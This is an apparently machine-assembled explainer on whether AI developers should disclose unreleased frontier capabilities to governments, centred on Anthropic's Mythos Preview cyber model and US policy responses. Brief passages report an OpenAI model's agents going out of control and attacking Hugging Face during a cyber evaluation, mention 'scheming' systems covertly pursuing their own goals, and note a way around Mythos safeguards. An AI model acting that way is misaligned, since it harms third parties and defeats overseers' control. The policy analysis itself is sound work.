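# Disclosure of Unreleased Frontier AI Capabilities to Governments and the Public

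## What are unreleased frontier capabilities, and how far ahead are they?

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability of its time. A handful of companies build them, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and most people use them through products such as ChatGPT and Claude. Staff at the developer work with a new model for weeks or months before the public can use it, and some models never leave the company. An unreleased model is a trained model available only inside its developer or to a few chosen partners. Its frontier capabilities are the things it can do better than any publicly available model. Governments and developers disagree about what companies should tell officials and citizens about such models, when, and in what form, and the answer depends largely on how far ahead these models are.

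### From training to release

Developers make a frontier model in two broad steps. In pretraining, a large computer adjusts the model on a very large body of data until it predicts the next fragment of text (a token) as well as possible. In post-training, engineers train the model further on chosen examples, or through reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards), to draw out useful abilities and shape its behavior. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, chief scientist Jakub Pachocki writes that nobody could tell beforehand which abilities would appear as prediction improved. When pretraining ends, the research team therefore has only a rough idea of what the new model can do.

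The next stage is internal deployment, in which a developer uses its own model for its own work, before or without releasing it. The best-documented case is Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model with a striking ability to find and exploit software flaws. In the model's system card (a developer's published report on a model's safety and capabilities), Anthropic says that early signs in training worried it enough to hold, for the first time, a 24-hour review of a model's behaviour before giving staff broad access. Staff began using an early version on 24 February 2026. Anthropic also kept a "helpful only" version without safeguards, which it used in some of its risk tests.

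Companies delay releasing a model for practical reasons as well as out of caution. *Under the Radar*, a mid-2026 paper from the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration, explains that staff need weeks to make a model refuse harmful requests, reduce its running costs and improve its performance on important tasks. During that time, the model is already useful to the company's own researchers and engineers.

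During the same weeks the developer runs capability evaluations, which test what a model can do, such as finding software flaws or completing long tasks. It compares the results with its capability thresholds, the levels of dangerous ability that a developer or government sets in advance to trigger a duty or safeguard. A model crosses one of Anthropic's thresholds if it could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use chemical or biological weapons of catastrophic potential. It crosses another if it compresses two years of progress in AI research into one. Governments may keep their thresholds secret. Under US Executive Order 14409, officials judge cyber ability against a classified benchmark, and the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) points out that the order has no public definition of the "covered frontier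 models" that pass it.

Some outsiders get access to models at this stage. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to several external groups, including government organisations, to test for risks such as cyberattack and loss of control. METR, a research organisation that measures how well models work on their own, evaluates models in partnership with developers. Its findings tend to become public at launch or later. *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists METR's report on OpenAI's GPT-5 as dated 7 August 2025, the day the model launched, and the one on the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet as dated 30 October 2024, about four months after Anthropic released it.

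Developers often release models in steps, starting with chosen partners. In April 2026, Anthropic offered Mythos Preview only to a small number of organisations, for defensive cybersecurity. In June 2026, OpenAI first released its GPT-5.6 series to a limited number of entities that the federal government had vetted, as the risk-intelligence firm RANE reported in *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026). Even if general release follows, the public may not receive everything the model can do. Anthropic's later Mythos 5 has a public counterpart, Fable 5, with safeguards that detect cyber requests and pass them to an older model, Opus 4.8. Anthropic reports in its system card for the pair that Fable 5 consequently performs at about the level of Opus 4.8 on cyber tasks. Most users therefore still cannot access Mythos 5's cyber capabilities.

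### What a developer knows first

A developer may know before anyone else that a model exists, what it can do, how the company uses it, and how the company made it. Outsiders can learn any one of these without the others, so a disclosure proposal is hard to assess unless it specifies which ones it covers.

The public can learn about an unreleased model by accident. On 26 March 2026, 30 days after internal use of Mythos Preview began, Fortune (2026) reported on the model following a data leak at Anthropic. The leaked material included a draft announcement that described the model as far ahead of any other in cyber capabilities. Test results were not available to readers until the system card came out twelve days later.

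People may also learn what a model can do before they can try it. In 2025 OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and *The Hidden AI Frontier*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), noted that the company would not release it for months. Developers' own knowledge is limited too. Mythos Preview reached the ceiling of many of Anthropic's most concrete tests, so the company had to rely on noisy trends and staff impressions. Anthropic also admits that it found oversights late in the process that had put it at risk of underestimating the model. The problem is general, since according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, models now reach the ceiling within months on evaluations meant to be challenging for years.

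Anthropic uses Mythos 5 and a stronger unreleased model, which it calls Model 2, "heavily" for coding, for agentic work (tasks that a model carries out over many steps) and for generating data, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). The America First Policy Institute cites Anthropic's own figures on the effect of such use, which show that in the second quarter of 2026 its staff's output of production code per person was eight times the average before 2025, and that AI wrote more than 80% of the code. Code volume is a crude measure of research progress, but it shows officials that the model is already being used to develop its successors, which a benchmark score cannot show.

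Developers usually guard their training methods and data most closely. Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview has long sections on abilities and risks, but describes the training data only as a "proprietary mix" of internet text, public and private datasets, and synthetic data. OpenAI disclosed more in late 2026, when Pachocki published its internal scores for perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next token (lower is better). On a logarithmic scale, the score was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and it has now fallen below 0.8. Pachocki conceded that the scores give competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position, but judged that the need for shared safety measures outweighed this. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reads the scores as showing a large advance from GPT-5.2 to GPT-6.2 and a further gap between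 GPT-6.2 and OpenAI's next internal model. Companies rarely publish numbers that place an unreleased model ahead of their released ones. Mowshowitz also notes that perplexity does not capture what post-training adds, and that scores from different developers are hard to compare.

### How long outsiders have waited

The disclosure lag is the time between a capability first existing inside a company and a given audience learning of it. One model can have several disclosure lags, because a government tester, a partner company and a newspaper reader may learn of the same capability weeks apart. The wait for access to the capability is longer still, and published figures often mix this wait with the disclosure lag.

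There are few dated cases. Two of the older ones come from *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?*, a post by Buck Shlegeris on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. The Model 2 case is based on Axios and on Mowshowitz's (2026) commentary, *Anthropic Risk Report*, which gives the date of the underlying information.

| Model | Start of the interval | End of the interval | Length | Source |
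|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | End of pretraining | Public release, March 2023 | About 7 months | Shlegeris |
| o1 (OpenAI) | Earlier work known as "Q*", by November 2023 | Public release, September 2024 | 10 months | Shlegeris |
| o3 (OpenAI) | Public announcement, December 2024 | Public release, April 2025 | 4 months | America First Policy Institute |
| Claude Mythos Preview (Anthropic) | Internal use, 24 February 2026 | System card and partner release, 7 April 2026 | 42 days | Anthropic |
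| Model 2 (Anthropic) | 15 July 2026 at the latest | Risk Report, 14 August 2026 | At least 30 days | Mowshowitz, Axios |

An average of these intervals would mean little because they start at different stages. GPT-4's seven months began before post-training, and the interval for o1 may begin before the model existed. The four months for o3 run from its announcement in December 2024 to its release, so they do not include any time OpenAI had the model before announcing it.

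The interval for Mythos Preview is the most certain, since both dates come from the developer. Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues put it at "at least six weeks" in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*. "At least" is sensible because the count starts on 24 February, when the model became widely available to staff, and the people training it had already seen its promise.

Model 2 is a harder case because Anthropic has no plans to release it, so a launch won't make its capabilities public. Anthropic describes it as one of many exploratory versions and reported a "noticeable improvement" on many internal tasks, though a smaller jump than the one from Opus 4.6 to Mythos. Mowshowitz reports that Model 2 scored 62.8% on a test of how far a model could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, against 54.8% for Mythos Preview and 50.3% for Mythos 5. The America First Policy Institute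 mentions reports that a successor to Mythos finished training in late June, but does not name the model. If it was Model 2, the public learned of it about seven weeks later.

Anthropic stated in the first Risk Report under its current safety policy that it publishes a system card with each release and expects to publish a Risk Report every three to six months. A model that is never released may never have a system card. The August report described the situation as of a month before publication, so a model that entered internal use just after that cut-off could, on this schedule alone, go unmentioned for about seven months.

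The industry-wide estimate in circulation comes from the America First Policy Institute, which said that as of early 2026, unreleased models at top companies had capabilities about two months ahead of the public frontier. The institute states this in one sentence, without a calculation, range or list of models, and does not explain how to measure a lead in months. The estimate is plausible beside the 42 days for Mythos Preview, but that figure is the time between two dates and does not directly measure how much better the model was than its public rivals. The two-month estimate is best read as an informed guess about the order of magnitude.

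Shlegeris gives a similar number, but it should not count as confirmation because it covers more than model capabilities. His median guess is that access to an AI company's private information would be worth about as much to him as seeing 2.5 months into the future. He counted everything that helps with safety work, including training methods and the trustworthiness of managers, and he ranked knowledge of model capabilities below knowledge of safety practice. He also describes himself as well connected, so the gap is presumably wider for a legislator or an ordinary citizen. He says he is unsure of the estimate, although he reports that company staff he asked gave similar ones.

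Analysts also disagree about whether the gap is growing or shrinking. Shlegeris argues that competition has pushed companies to release sooner, and that OpenAI could probably no longer hold back a leading model for seven months. He expects this pressure to weaken if one company pulls clearly ahead, for example because its models speed up its own research. The America First Policy Institute thinks the gap is probably already widening, since developers now offer their strongest models to selected partners first. The dated cases partly support both views. Outsiders learned of Mythos Preview much sooner than of GPT-4, but Anthropic did not offer it to the general public and has no plans to offer Model 2 to anyone outside the company.

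For some developers, the lag between development and release is indefinite. Safe Superintelligence, founded by OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever, has never released a model. The America First Policy Institute counts it among the top developers and asserts that the US government has no visibility into it. Outsiders cannot verify either claim because they have no model to test and a confidential briefing to the government would leave no public trace.

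### From months to capability

A lag in months is easier to interpret alongside the pace of progress. One common measure is METR's time horizon, the length of tasks, based on how long they take a skilled person, that a model completes half the time. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, both published estimates in mid-2026 that this kind of measure doubles about every four months. At that rate, if the best unreleased model is L months ahead of the best public model, its time horizon is 2^(L/4) times as long. If the public model's horizon is ten hours, the unreleased model's would be about 14 hours at a lag of two months, 20 at four months and 28 at six.

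The formula assumes that L is a true lead in capability. The calendar wait before release is only a rough substitute, since developers keep improving a model while they prepare to release it. The formula also assumes smooth growth, but models arrive in steps. Anthropic judged the gains of Mythos Preview to be above its previous trend, and those of Model 2 were smaller. Business Today's *'Stop training new models'* summarises November 2026 press reports that unreleased models at OpenAI and Anthropic are far more capable than public ones, but those reports give no figure that could settle how large the present step is.

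The lead of unreleased models depends as much on the doubling time, meaning how long it takes for the length of tasks AI can complete to double, as on the lag before release. METR's January 2026 data pointed to a doubling time of about three months since 2024. At that pace, lags of two, four and six months would let unreleased models complete tasks 1.6, 2.5 and 4 times as long as public models can. At seven months per doubling, roughly the average since 2019, the ratios are 1.2, 1.5 and 1.8. If AI sped up AI research until the doubling time was two months, a two-month lag would mean tasks twice as long. A company's lead over the public could therefore grow even if its release timetable stayed the same.

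Even the starting value H is uncertain for frontier models. METR estimated the horizon of an early version of Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and warned in May 2026 that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. The formula therefore extrapolates beyond the range in which anyone has good measurements. Developers' own measurements are not much better. Anthropic said in its August report that it was less confident in its assessment of Model 2 than in earlier assessments, because its most concrete task-based tests no longer detected gains in capability.

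## Have unannounced AI advances taken governments by surprise?

A policy surprise occurs when a new capability forces officials to make decisions before they have prepared any options. Sometimes officials did not know the capability existed, and earlier disclosure would have helped. In other cases they knew, or could have read about it in public, but had no plan, staff or legal power ready, and more notice alone would have changed little. Claude Mythos Preview is the best case for telling these causes apart, because press reports and Anthropic's documents show when US officials learned much of what they knew about it.

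### Mythos Preview before the announcement

Signs that AI would soon be good at hacking were public well before April 2026. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Anthropic disclosed in late 2025 that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used AI agents against roughly 30 targets, with the AI doing 80–90% of the tactical work. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, Yoshua Bengio, a prominent AI scientist, had also observed that advanced models were finding large numbers of "zero-days", flaws unknown to the software's developers. But in The Hill's *Anthropic’s Mythos puts DC, Wall Street on high alert* (2026), Dean Ball, who co-wrote the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, says that some officials had predicted a plateau the previous summer and that the administration "was not prepared to deal with this".

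Anthropic's relations with the government were collapsing around the time its staff began using the model on 24 February, because the company had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for fully autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance. President Trump announced that month that the government would stop doing business with Anthropic, and the Pentagon moved to label it a supply chain risk. AP, in a report carried by Newsmax, calls this an unprecedented move against a US company. A federal judge blocked enforcement of Trump's directive in March. Officials therefore had a political reason to avoid Anthropic when it had urgent information for them.

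It is unclear when Anthropic first warned government officials. On 29 March, Axios reported that the company was privately telling top officials that the model made large-scale cyberattacks much more likely in 2026. Fortune (2026) wrote on 10 April that Anthropic had given such warnings "at least a month ago", which would mean within about two weeks of first internal use. Fortune credits Axios for this, but the 29 March Axios report gives no starting date. The safer date is 29 March, three days after a data leak made the model's existence public.

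An unnamed Anthropic official said that before launching Mythos, the company briefed senior people across the U.S. government on how the model could serve both attackers and defenders. The official's account appears in Defense One's *Spy agencies eye new Anthropic AI model that spots cyber flaws* (2026) and in Bloomberg's *White House works to give U.S. agencies Anthropic Mythos AI*. Those briefed included staff at the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which defends civilian federal networks and helps utilities, banks and hospitals protect theirs. They also included staff at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department office that tests AI models under voluntary agreements. This is the company's version, and it had an interest in appearing responsible. No agency has publicly given its own dates for the briefings.

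The White House was involved by about the end of March. A week before the Mythos launch, Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent questioned technology executives, including Anthropic's Dario Amodei, about AI model security and how to respond to cyberattacks, according to a CNBC report relayed by Reuters (Varghese, 2026, *Vance, Bessent questioned tech giants on AI security before Anthropic's Mythos release*). The Wall Street Journal's *How Anthropic’s Mythos threw the White House AI strategy into chaos* (2026) describes an April call on which Vance, alarmed after a White House briefing, told chief executives that such models could disrupt small-town banks, hospitals and water plants. The two reports may describe the same call, although their lists of participants differ.

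Before the public launch, the vice president, the Treasury secretary and two technical agencies all knew that AI-driven hacking was about to get worse, and at least the agencies knew what Anthropic's model could do. No federal law let them demand access, order tests or delay the launch, but they could ask Anthropic to let federal defenders use the model early, which would have been valuable. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), many of its partner companies had been using the model for several weeks by 7 April. Government bodies had taken part in outside testing, but testing the model is different from using it to scan an agency's own systems for flaws. Bloomberg reported that, as of mid-April, neither Anthropic nor the government had said which agencies, if any, had early access.

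### From the announcement to the executive order

On 7 April, Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, a limited release of the model to about 50 organisations. On the same day, Bessent and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, met Wall Street leaders in Washington and urged them to use the model to look for weaknesses in their own systems. Officials could hardly have arranged that meeting after the announcement, so the timing is good evidence that they used the advance notice they had.

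Federal agencies were slower to protect themselves. On 14 April, the chief information officer at the White House budget office emailed Cabinet departments to say that his office was setting up protections so that they could start using Mythos, but he gave no timetable and did not promise access. A week later, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that CISA still did not have the model. The National Security Agency (NSA), the Pentagon's signals intelligence agency, was using it despite the Pentagon's ban on the company. CAISI was reportedly testing it.

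Anthropic had briefed CISA before the launch, so the agency's trouble was not a lack of information. CISA had lost more than a third of its workforce, and Trump had proposed cutting its next budget by as much as $707 million. Axios' *Funding cuts, political battles muddy Trump's response to Mythos* (2026) also reports that officials were reluctant to engage with the subject at all because of the lawsuit over the supply chain label. Axios could not establish whether the turmoil inside CISA explained the delay.

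Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, and Bessent met Amodei on 17 April, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Amodei meets Wiles and Bessent at the White House*. By then the government no longer depended on Anthropic's claims about Mythos, because the UK AI Security Institute had tested the model and called it a "step up" over earlier systems. The White House could still negotiate over access, and The Next Web describes a possible deal in which civilian agencies would get Mythos for defence and the administration would withdraw or narrow the supply chain label. Asked about the meeting that day, Trump said he had no idea about it.

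Governments outside the United States had fewer options because the developer, Anthropic, was a US company. The governor of the Bank of England named Mythos as a cybersecurity risk in a speech on 15 April, and a Bank-led resilience group began convening an emergency briefing. The European Commission was in talks with Anthropic about models the company had not yet released in Europe. Both had to wait for Anthropic, which was under pressure from the US government, to decide who could use Mythos.

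The Journal reported in May that administration officials had asked Anthropic to hold off on giving more companies access. An earlier Journal story had attributed the government's objection to a shortage of computing power, but Anthropic denies in Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026) that computing power was a constraint. Anthropic did not announce a wider group of about 150 new organisations until 2 June, after what its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) describes as weeks of collaboration with partners and the US government. The informal request seems to have had some influence, although Anthropic does not say that it waited because of it.

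Knowledge spread unevenly through the government. According to Washington Technology's *Anthropic held cyberthreat briefings with agency CIOs last month* (2026), Anthropic briefed agency technology chiefs on 7 and 8 May, a month after the announcement, and members of a House committee later that month. Also in May, Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let CAISI test their models before release, as OpenAI and Anthropic already did. The Next Web notes that CAISI cannot delay or block a release.

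The administration also drafted an executive order, which Trump was due to sign on 21 May but pulled hours beforehand. Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) quotes a source who said the main reason was that Trump "just hates regulation". It also reports that Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, xAI's Elon Musk and David Sacks, the venture capitalist who had advised Trump on AI, all spoke with him between Wednesday night and Thursday morning. On 2 June Trump signed a version that cut the voluntary window for government access before wider release from 90 days to 30. Sean Cooksey, a former counsel to Vance now at the lobbying firm BGR (2026), judged the two texts otherwise "practically the same". By then partners had had Mythos Preview for at least eight weeks, so in practice the order could only prepare officials for the next model.

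CISA started later still. Three unnamed sources in Insurance Journal's *US Cyber Agency Is Using Anthropic’s Mythos to Audit Government Code* (2026) said the agency was using Mythos to scan government code by 6 July. That was 90 days after the announcement and more than four months after Anthropic's staff began using the model.

### The test on classified systems

Sometime in these months, Anthropic and US intelligence agencies ran Mythos against highly sensitive government computer systems. The public learned of this when Senator Mark Warner, vice chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, mentioned it at a Banking Committee hearing on 11 June. He said the tool "broke into almost all of our classified systems" in hours rather than weeks, and attributed the claim to General Joshua Rudd, who heads the NSA and US Cyber Command.

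An unnamed US official gave AP a more modest account, confirming that the model had identified certain vulnerabilities within hours but saying this did not mean it had been able to exploit them in that time. A vulnerability is a flaw that might let an attacker in, while exploiting it means building a working attack and getting past any other defences. The official's statement leaves open whether the model managed this later, or whether anyone asked it to try.

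Neither account is strong evidence. Warner was repeating someone else's briefing in a hearing, where "broke into" may have been shorthand. The official was anonymous and had reason to play down the weakness of classified networks. The NSA and Anthropic declined to comment, and nobody has published how many systems they tested, what access the model had at the start or how serious the flaws were. For now, the official's version is the better one to rely on, because it is the narrower claim and is common to both accounts. Even so, the government learned within hours, through a cooperative test rather than an attack, that some of its most protected systems had flaws it did not know about.

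### DeepSeek's R1

DeepSeek, a Chinese company, had earlier caused a different kind of shock with a model that anyone could download. It released R1 on 20 January 2025 with the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and a paper explaining how it had taught R1 to reason step by step. On 27 January, the chipmaker Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value, and Trump called the release a wake-up call for US industry.

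Much of what alarmed people had been public for weeks. DeepSeek had shown a preview of its reasoning model in November 2024. In December it published V3, the base model from which it built R1, with a technical report. In the report, DeepSeek estimated that the final training run cost about $5.6 million and noted that this figure excluded earlier research and experiments. People who were later alarmed often ignored that qualification. Officials could have read the report about a month before the stock market reacted.

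DeepSeek did not disclose how many advanced chips it had or how much it had spent in total, and those facts mattered for judging whether US limits on chip exports were working. But officials already knew enough about the capability itself to plan a response, so they failed mostly by not paying attention. A US reporting law would not have revealed the missing facts, because DeepSeek was outside US jurisdiction.

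The Mythos Preview case began differently. For the first 30 days, only Anthropic and those it chose to tell knew what the model could do, and public sources would not have revealed it. The two cases look more alike after the leak on 26 March and the announcement on 7 April, because the slowest parts of the US response came when the main facts were already public.

### Was the alarm justified?

Some critics doubted that the model deserved this reaction. AP reported in April that some industry experts questioned whether Anthropic's claims were a marketing ploy. In June, more than 100 cybersecurity experts and leaders, from companies including Adobe and Nvidia, wrote to the government that the Mythos models were "quite good" at finding and weaponising flaws but "not uniquely good". Many of the signatories use other models for security audits, so they are well placed to compare, but they were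 also asking the government to lift restrictions on Anthropic's models, which gave them a reason to play down the danger.

Anthropic partly agreed with them. Jack Clark, its co-founder and policy chief, said in April that other companies would have similar systems within a few months and that Chinese models with freely available weights would follow 12 to 18 months later. His first prediction was right. By early May OpenAI had previewed GPT-5.5-Cyber, whose capabilities the Journal described as similar.

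The evidence that Mythos Preview was a real advance is reasonably good, though much of it comes from its developer, Anthropic. The model found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. It also found a 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without detecting it. The maintainers have since patched both, so the evidence for these flaws is not just Anthropic's word. Outsiders could not check most of the thousands of other flaws Anthropic claimed in April, because publishing the details would have helped attackers. For these, Anthropic published only a cryptographic hash, a kind of fingerprint that lets it prove later that it already had the details. The most independent assessment, by the UK AI Security Institute, was more measured. It found that Mythos Preview could exploit systems with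 "weak security posture", which is a weaker claim than that it could defeat well-defended ones.

The most telling reaction came from Sacks, a long-standing critic of Anthropic. He accused the company of scaring people with a "Chicken Little routine", but gave it credit this time and called the cyber threat "more on the real side". He reasoned that as models get better at coding, they also get better at finding bugs, and then at combining several bugs into a working attack. He did not think this called for new oversight. By May he was saying that Mythos was not the existential threat people were treating it as, provided everyone used the tools to strengthen their defences. A source told Axios that Sacks "hated" the draft order.

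If, as Sacks argues, better hacking follows naturally from better coding, officials could have planned for it without a private warning from Anthropic, and the administration's cuts to CISA look worse. But officials cannot predict from a trend which company will reach a given capability first or in which month, and that is information that developers have and officials do not.

### How surprise does harm

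The most direct harm is that defenders have no time to patch. Glasswing partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by early June, and defenders have to fix each one before attackers find it. Anthropic's restricted release gave large technology companies a head start, but Axios reports that critical infrastructure companies were not well represented in the first group given access. Those companies also have the hardest job, because repairing the devices that run a cargo ship or a cell tower takes more than a software update. Fortune reports that some security experts wanted a general release instead, so that every defender could use the model. That would have helped smaller operators but given attackers the model at the same time.

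Surprise can also lead governments to write rules for the wrong capability. After DeepSeek released R1, Italy's data protection authority blocked the company's app, and Taiwan and Australia barred it from government devices. These measures addressed where the app sent users' data, but the model itself remained free to download. The US order of June 2026 better targets the capability that prompted it, but because that capability was cyber, the order covers models based on their cyber ability alone. Eight days after Trump signed it, a proposal described in Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* called for mandatory testing for biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research as well. The order would not cover a model that was dangerous in one of those areas but ordinary at hacking.

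There is weaker evidence that secrecy caused hurried emergency measures. The clearest example of such a measure is the export-control directive of 12 June, which led Anthropic to switch off its newest models for all customers. By then the capabilities of the Mythos line had been public for two months, and news of a way around the model's safeguards prompted the directive. The executive order was also rushed, but Anthropic had announced the model six weeks before Trump pulled the first draft. Disagreement within the administration explains that episode better than late notice does.

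### What earlier notice would have changed

If Anthropic had told the White House about Mythos Preview on 24 February, 33 days before the first firmly dated report of its warnings, and every later step had followed at the same pace, Trump would have signed the order around the end of April. That would have been before OpenAI previewed a similar model. The Hill reports that the White House stepped up its response within days of being informed, which suggests that the timing of notice affects when officials start to act.

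A warning in February might not have gone so smoothly. It would have been vague, since Anthropic had not yet found most of the flaws that made the announcement so alarming, and the agencies would have received it in the same month that Trump told them to stop dealing with the company.

The case of the Federal Reserve's payment systems is another reason for caution about concluding that AI advances surprised governments. Banks had warned for years that an outage could disable these systems, one of which, Fedwire, carried more than $283 trillion in the first quarter of 2026. Mueller (2026), in *Threats to US payment rails helped trigger Bessent's AI worries*, reports for Semafor that Bessent became more active in AI policy after financial institutions raised this danger again in connection with advanced models. The weakness was already known, but a frightening new model made it a higher priority.

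Access to Mythos Preview seems to have mattered more than early notice of it. CISA and some companies both heard about the model before the public did, but only the companies had access to it and terms for using it, and they were already scanning their software with it in March. Defense One (2026) reported that even in June, federal technology leaders were complaining privately that the White House cyber office had not adequately briefed them on how to use the model to find flaws. Notice in February would have let CISA start work sooner only if someone had also settled the terms of access, and the White House was then trying to cut Anthropic off.

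## Why tell a government about a model before its release?

US officials learned about Mythos Preview through private briefings whose timing and wording Anthropic chose. Several groups of researchers want to replace such improvised contact with confidential reports, which a developer gives to an authority that must not publish them. They offer five main reasons, each with its own premises, so a reader can accept one and reject another. Some hold only if officials can do something useful within weeks, while others would justify a report even if officials only read and filed it.

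### Time to defend

Attackers will probably get any dangerous capability eventually, through a public release, theft or a rival's model. If defenders can do something useful before then, they gain from hearing about it sooner. O'Brien, Ee and colleagues (2024) interviewed 66 experts and then built a reporting scheme on this reasoning in *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities*. They want to give defenders "maximal time to respond" before the capability becomes public knowledge. Officials could use that time to study the effect on systems such as the electricity grid, order tests of similar models, use the model itself to find and fix flaws, or ask DNA synthesis companies to screen orders more carefully. The time helps, they add, only while attackers do not know that the capability exists or cannot get a model that has it.

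The date of the report can matter, as an invented example shows. A developer uses a model internally for 72 days before partners get it. The model has found flaws in widely used software, and defenders who know about the flaws patch half of the remaining vulnerable systems every 30 days. If the developer reports the flaws on day 0, defenders patch 1 − 2^(−72/30), or about 81%, of the systems before partners get the model. If it reports them 30 days before partner access, defenders patch 50%. Thirty days is the limit on the voluntary window in Executive Order 14409, which comes before trusted partners get the model, according to TechCentral's *US government puts GPT-5.6 behind closed doors*.

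The early report cuts the share of systems still exposed from 50% to 19%. The gain is smaller if the internal period is shorter. Mythos Preview was used internally for 42 days before its release to partners, so a day-0 report would have cut the exposed share only from 50% to 38%.

These figures apply only if defenders know what to patch. If the developer reports only that its model is very good at hacking, defenders can't start patching until they get the details.

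| What defenders receive | Share protected when partners get the model |
|---|---|
| List of flaws on day 0 | 81% |
| List of flaws on day 42 (30 days before partner access) | 50% |
| General warning on day 0, list on day 42, no action in between | 50% |
| General warning on day 0, no list, general hardening protects half the remaining systems every 60 days | 56% |
| The same, but hardening takes 90 days to protect half | 43% |
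| General warning only, no action | 0% |

General hardening means measures that help against unknown flaws. For this, Anthropic recommends secure default settings, multi-factor authentication and thorough logs. In the example, a vague early warning beats a precise one on day 42 only if hardening protects half the remaining systems in less than 72 days. The top row is also optimistic, because a developer rarely has a full list of flaws on the day staff start using a model.

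The best objection to this argument is that defenders are short of people rather than time. By 22 May 2026 Anthropic had reported an estimated 530 serious flaws to the maintainers of open-source software, who had patched 75 of them, or 14%. For flaws of all severities, the company's dashboard on the same day, as quoted on the security mailing list Openwall (2026), showed 97 patched out of 1,596, or 6%. Anthropic points out that it was early in the usual 90-day window and that some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it, so both figures probably understate the work done. But some maintainers had asked the company to slow down because they could not keep up. The formula assumes that defenders patch faster when there is more to patch, but an overloaded volunteer gets through a queue at a fixed rate. For such software, earlier notice helps mainly if money or staff come with it.

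### Danger without any release

A model can do harm while it is still inside the company. Someone may steal its weights, an employee may misuse it, or the model may act in ways its developer neither intended nor noticed. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) pays particular attention to "scheming" systems, which would covertly pursue their own goals. A duty to inform the government only at release would come too late for dangers that begin with internal deployment. According to *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025), OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before releasing it, and such a duty would not have covered that period.

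This argument was largely theoretical until July 2026, when OpenAI admitted that one of its models had gone out of control and attacked Hugging Face, which makes open-source machine learning tools. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reports that a House Republican cited the disclosure the same week as proof that CAISI's work was urgent. METR's August investigation found that the agents involved were taking part in a cyber evaluation, so the harm came from a test rather than customer use.

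One objection is that only the developer can contain these risks, because it controls the computers and the staff. This is a fair point about loss of control. By OpenAI's own account, the attack took place on 11–13 July and the company discovered that its agents were responsible on 20 July, so it could not have warned anyone in time. But it could have told officials earlier that it was running such tests and how it confined the agents, which might have led someone to ask whether the confinement was good enough. The objection is weaker for theft, because intelligence agencies may know which foreign services are trying to steal a model when its developer does not. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that officials could ask or compel the owner to tighten security.

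### What only the developer knows

Markets work badly when the seller knows far more about a product than anyone else, and governments often respond by requiring disclosure. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) compares AI with medicines. Drug companies must give the US Food and Drug Administration detailed trial protocols and results before and during testing, when the risks are least understood. AI companies have few duties until release, and their internal use of a model gives outsiders no sign of what exists.

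The comparison with drug regulation is imperfect because an unreleased model has no buyers to protect. The people who need the information are those who bear the risk without being customers, such as a hospital whose software the model could break into. This arguably strengthens the case for telling a government, because such a hospital has no contract through which to demand answers. But a drug regulator can also refuse approval, and a confidential report alone does not give officials that power.

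A more serious difficulty is that the developer may not know much either. Mythos Preview had reached the ceiling of Anthropic's most concrete tests, so Anthropic could not use them to tell a government the limits of the model's abilities. Officials who want to know more than the developer does would have to test the model themselves.

### Better rules and forecasts

The case that disclosure leads to better rules comes mainly from Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024). *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* argues that officials cannot set sensible goals for regulating a technology unless they can see how it works and who uses it. Its example is the European Union's AI Act, whose early drafts did not deal with foundation models (the general-purpose models behind products like ChatGPT). O'Brien and colleagues add that the cost of training a model of a given ability falls over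 time, so many more organisations will later be able to build models as strong as today's best. Officials who track the strongest models can plan for that spread even if no single report calls for emergency action.

Secrecy limits this benefit, because legislators can hardly defend a law with evidence they may not cite, and citizens cannot check whether officials read the evidence correctly. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that the administration finalised its testing framework by the beginning of August 2026 but has not published it, and that neither the government nor the companies have to say who took part. An agency could partly solve the problem by publishing combined findings that identify no company. But according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, the US administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments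 of models in June. A forecaster would also need results from the same tests at regular intervals, which developers do not supply when they choose their own tests and dates.

### Safer practice inside companies

Kolt and colleagues also expect reporting to make developers more careful. A company that must show its safety tests to outsiders has less to gain from rushing, and careless developers come under pressure to match the better ones. The paper draws on the long-standing reporting systems in aviation, healthcare and finance. These analogies are reasonable, but they aren't evidence that reporting has made any AI developer more careful.

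A legal requirement to disclose safety test results could backfire. Some developers may test less rigorously, because a company that never looks for a dangerous capability has nothing to report. Lawmakers could address this by requiring the tests as well as the report, or by shielding companies from liability for what they disclose.

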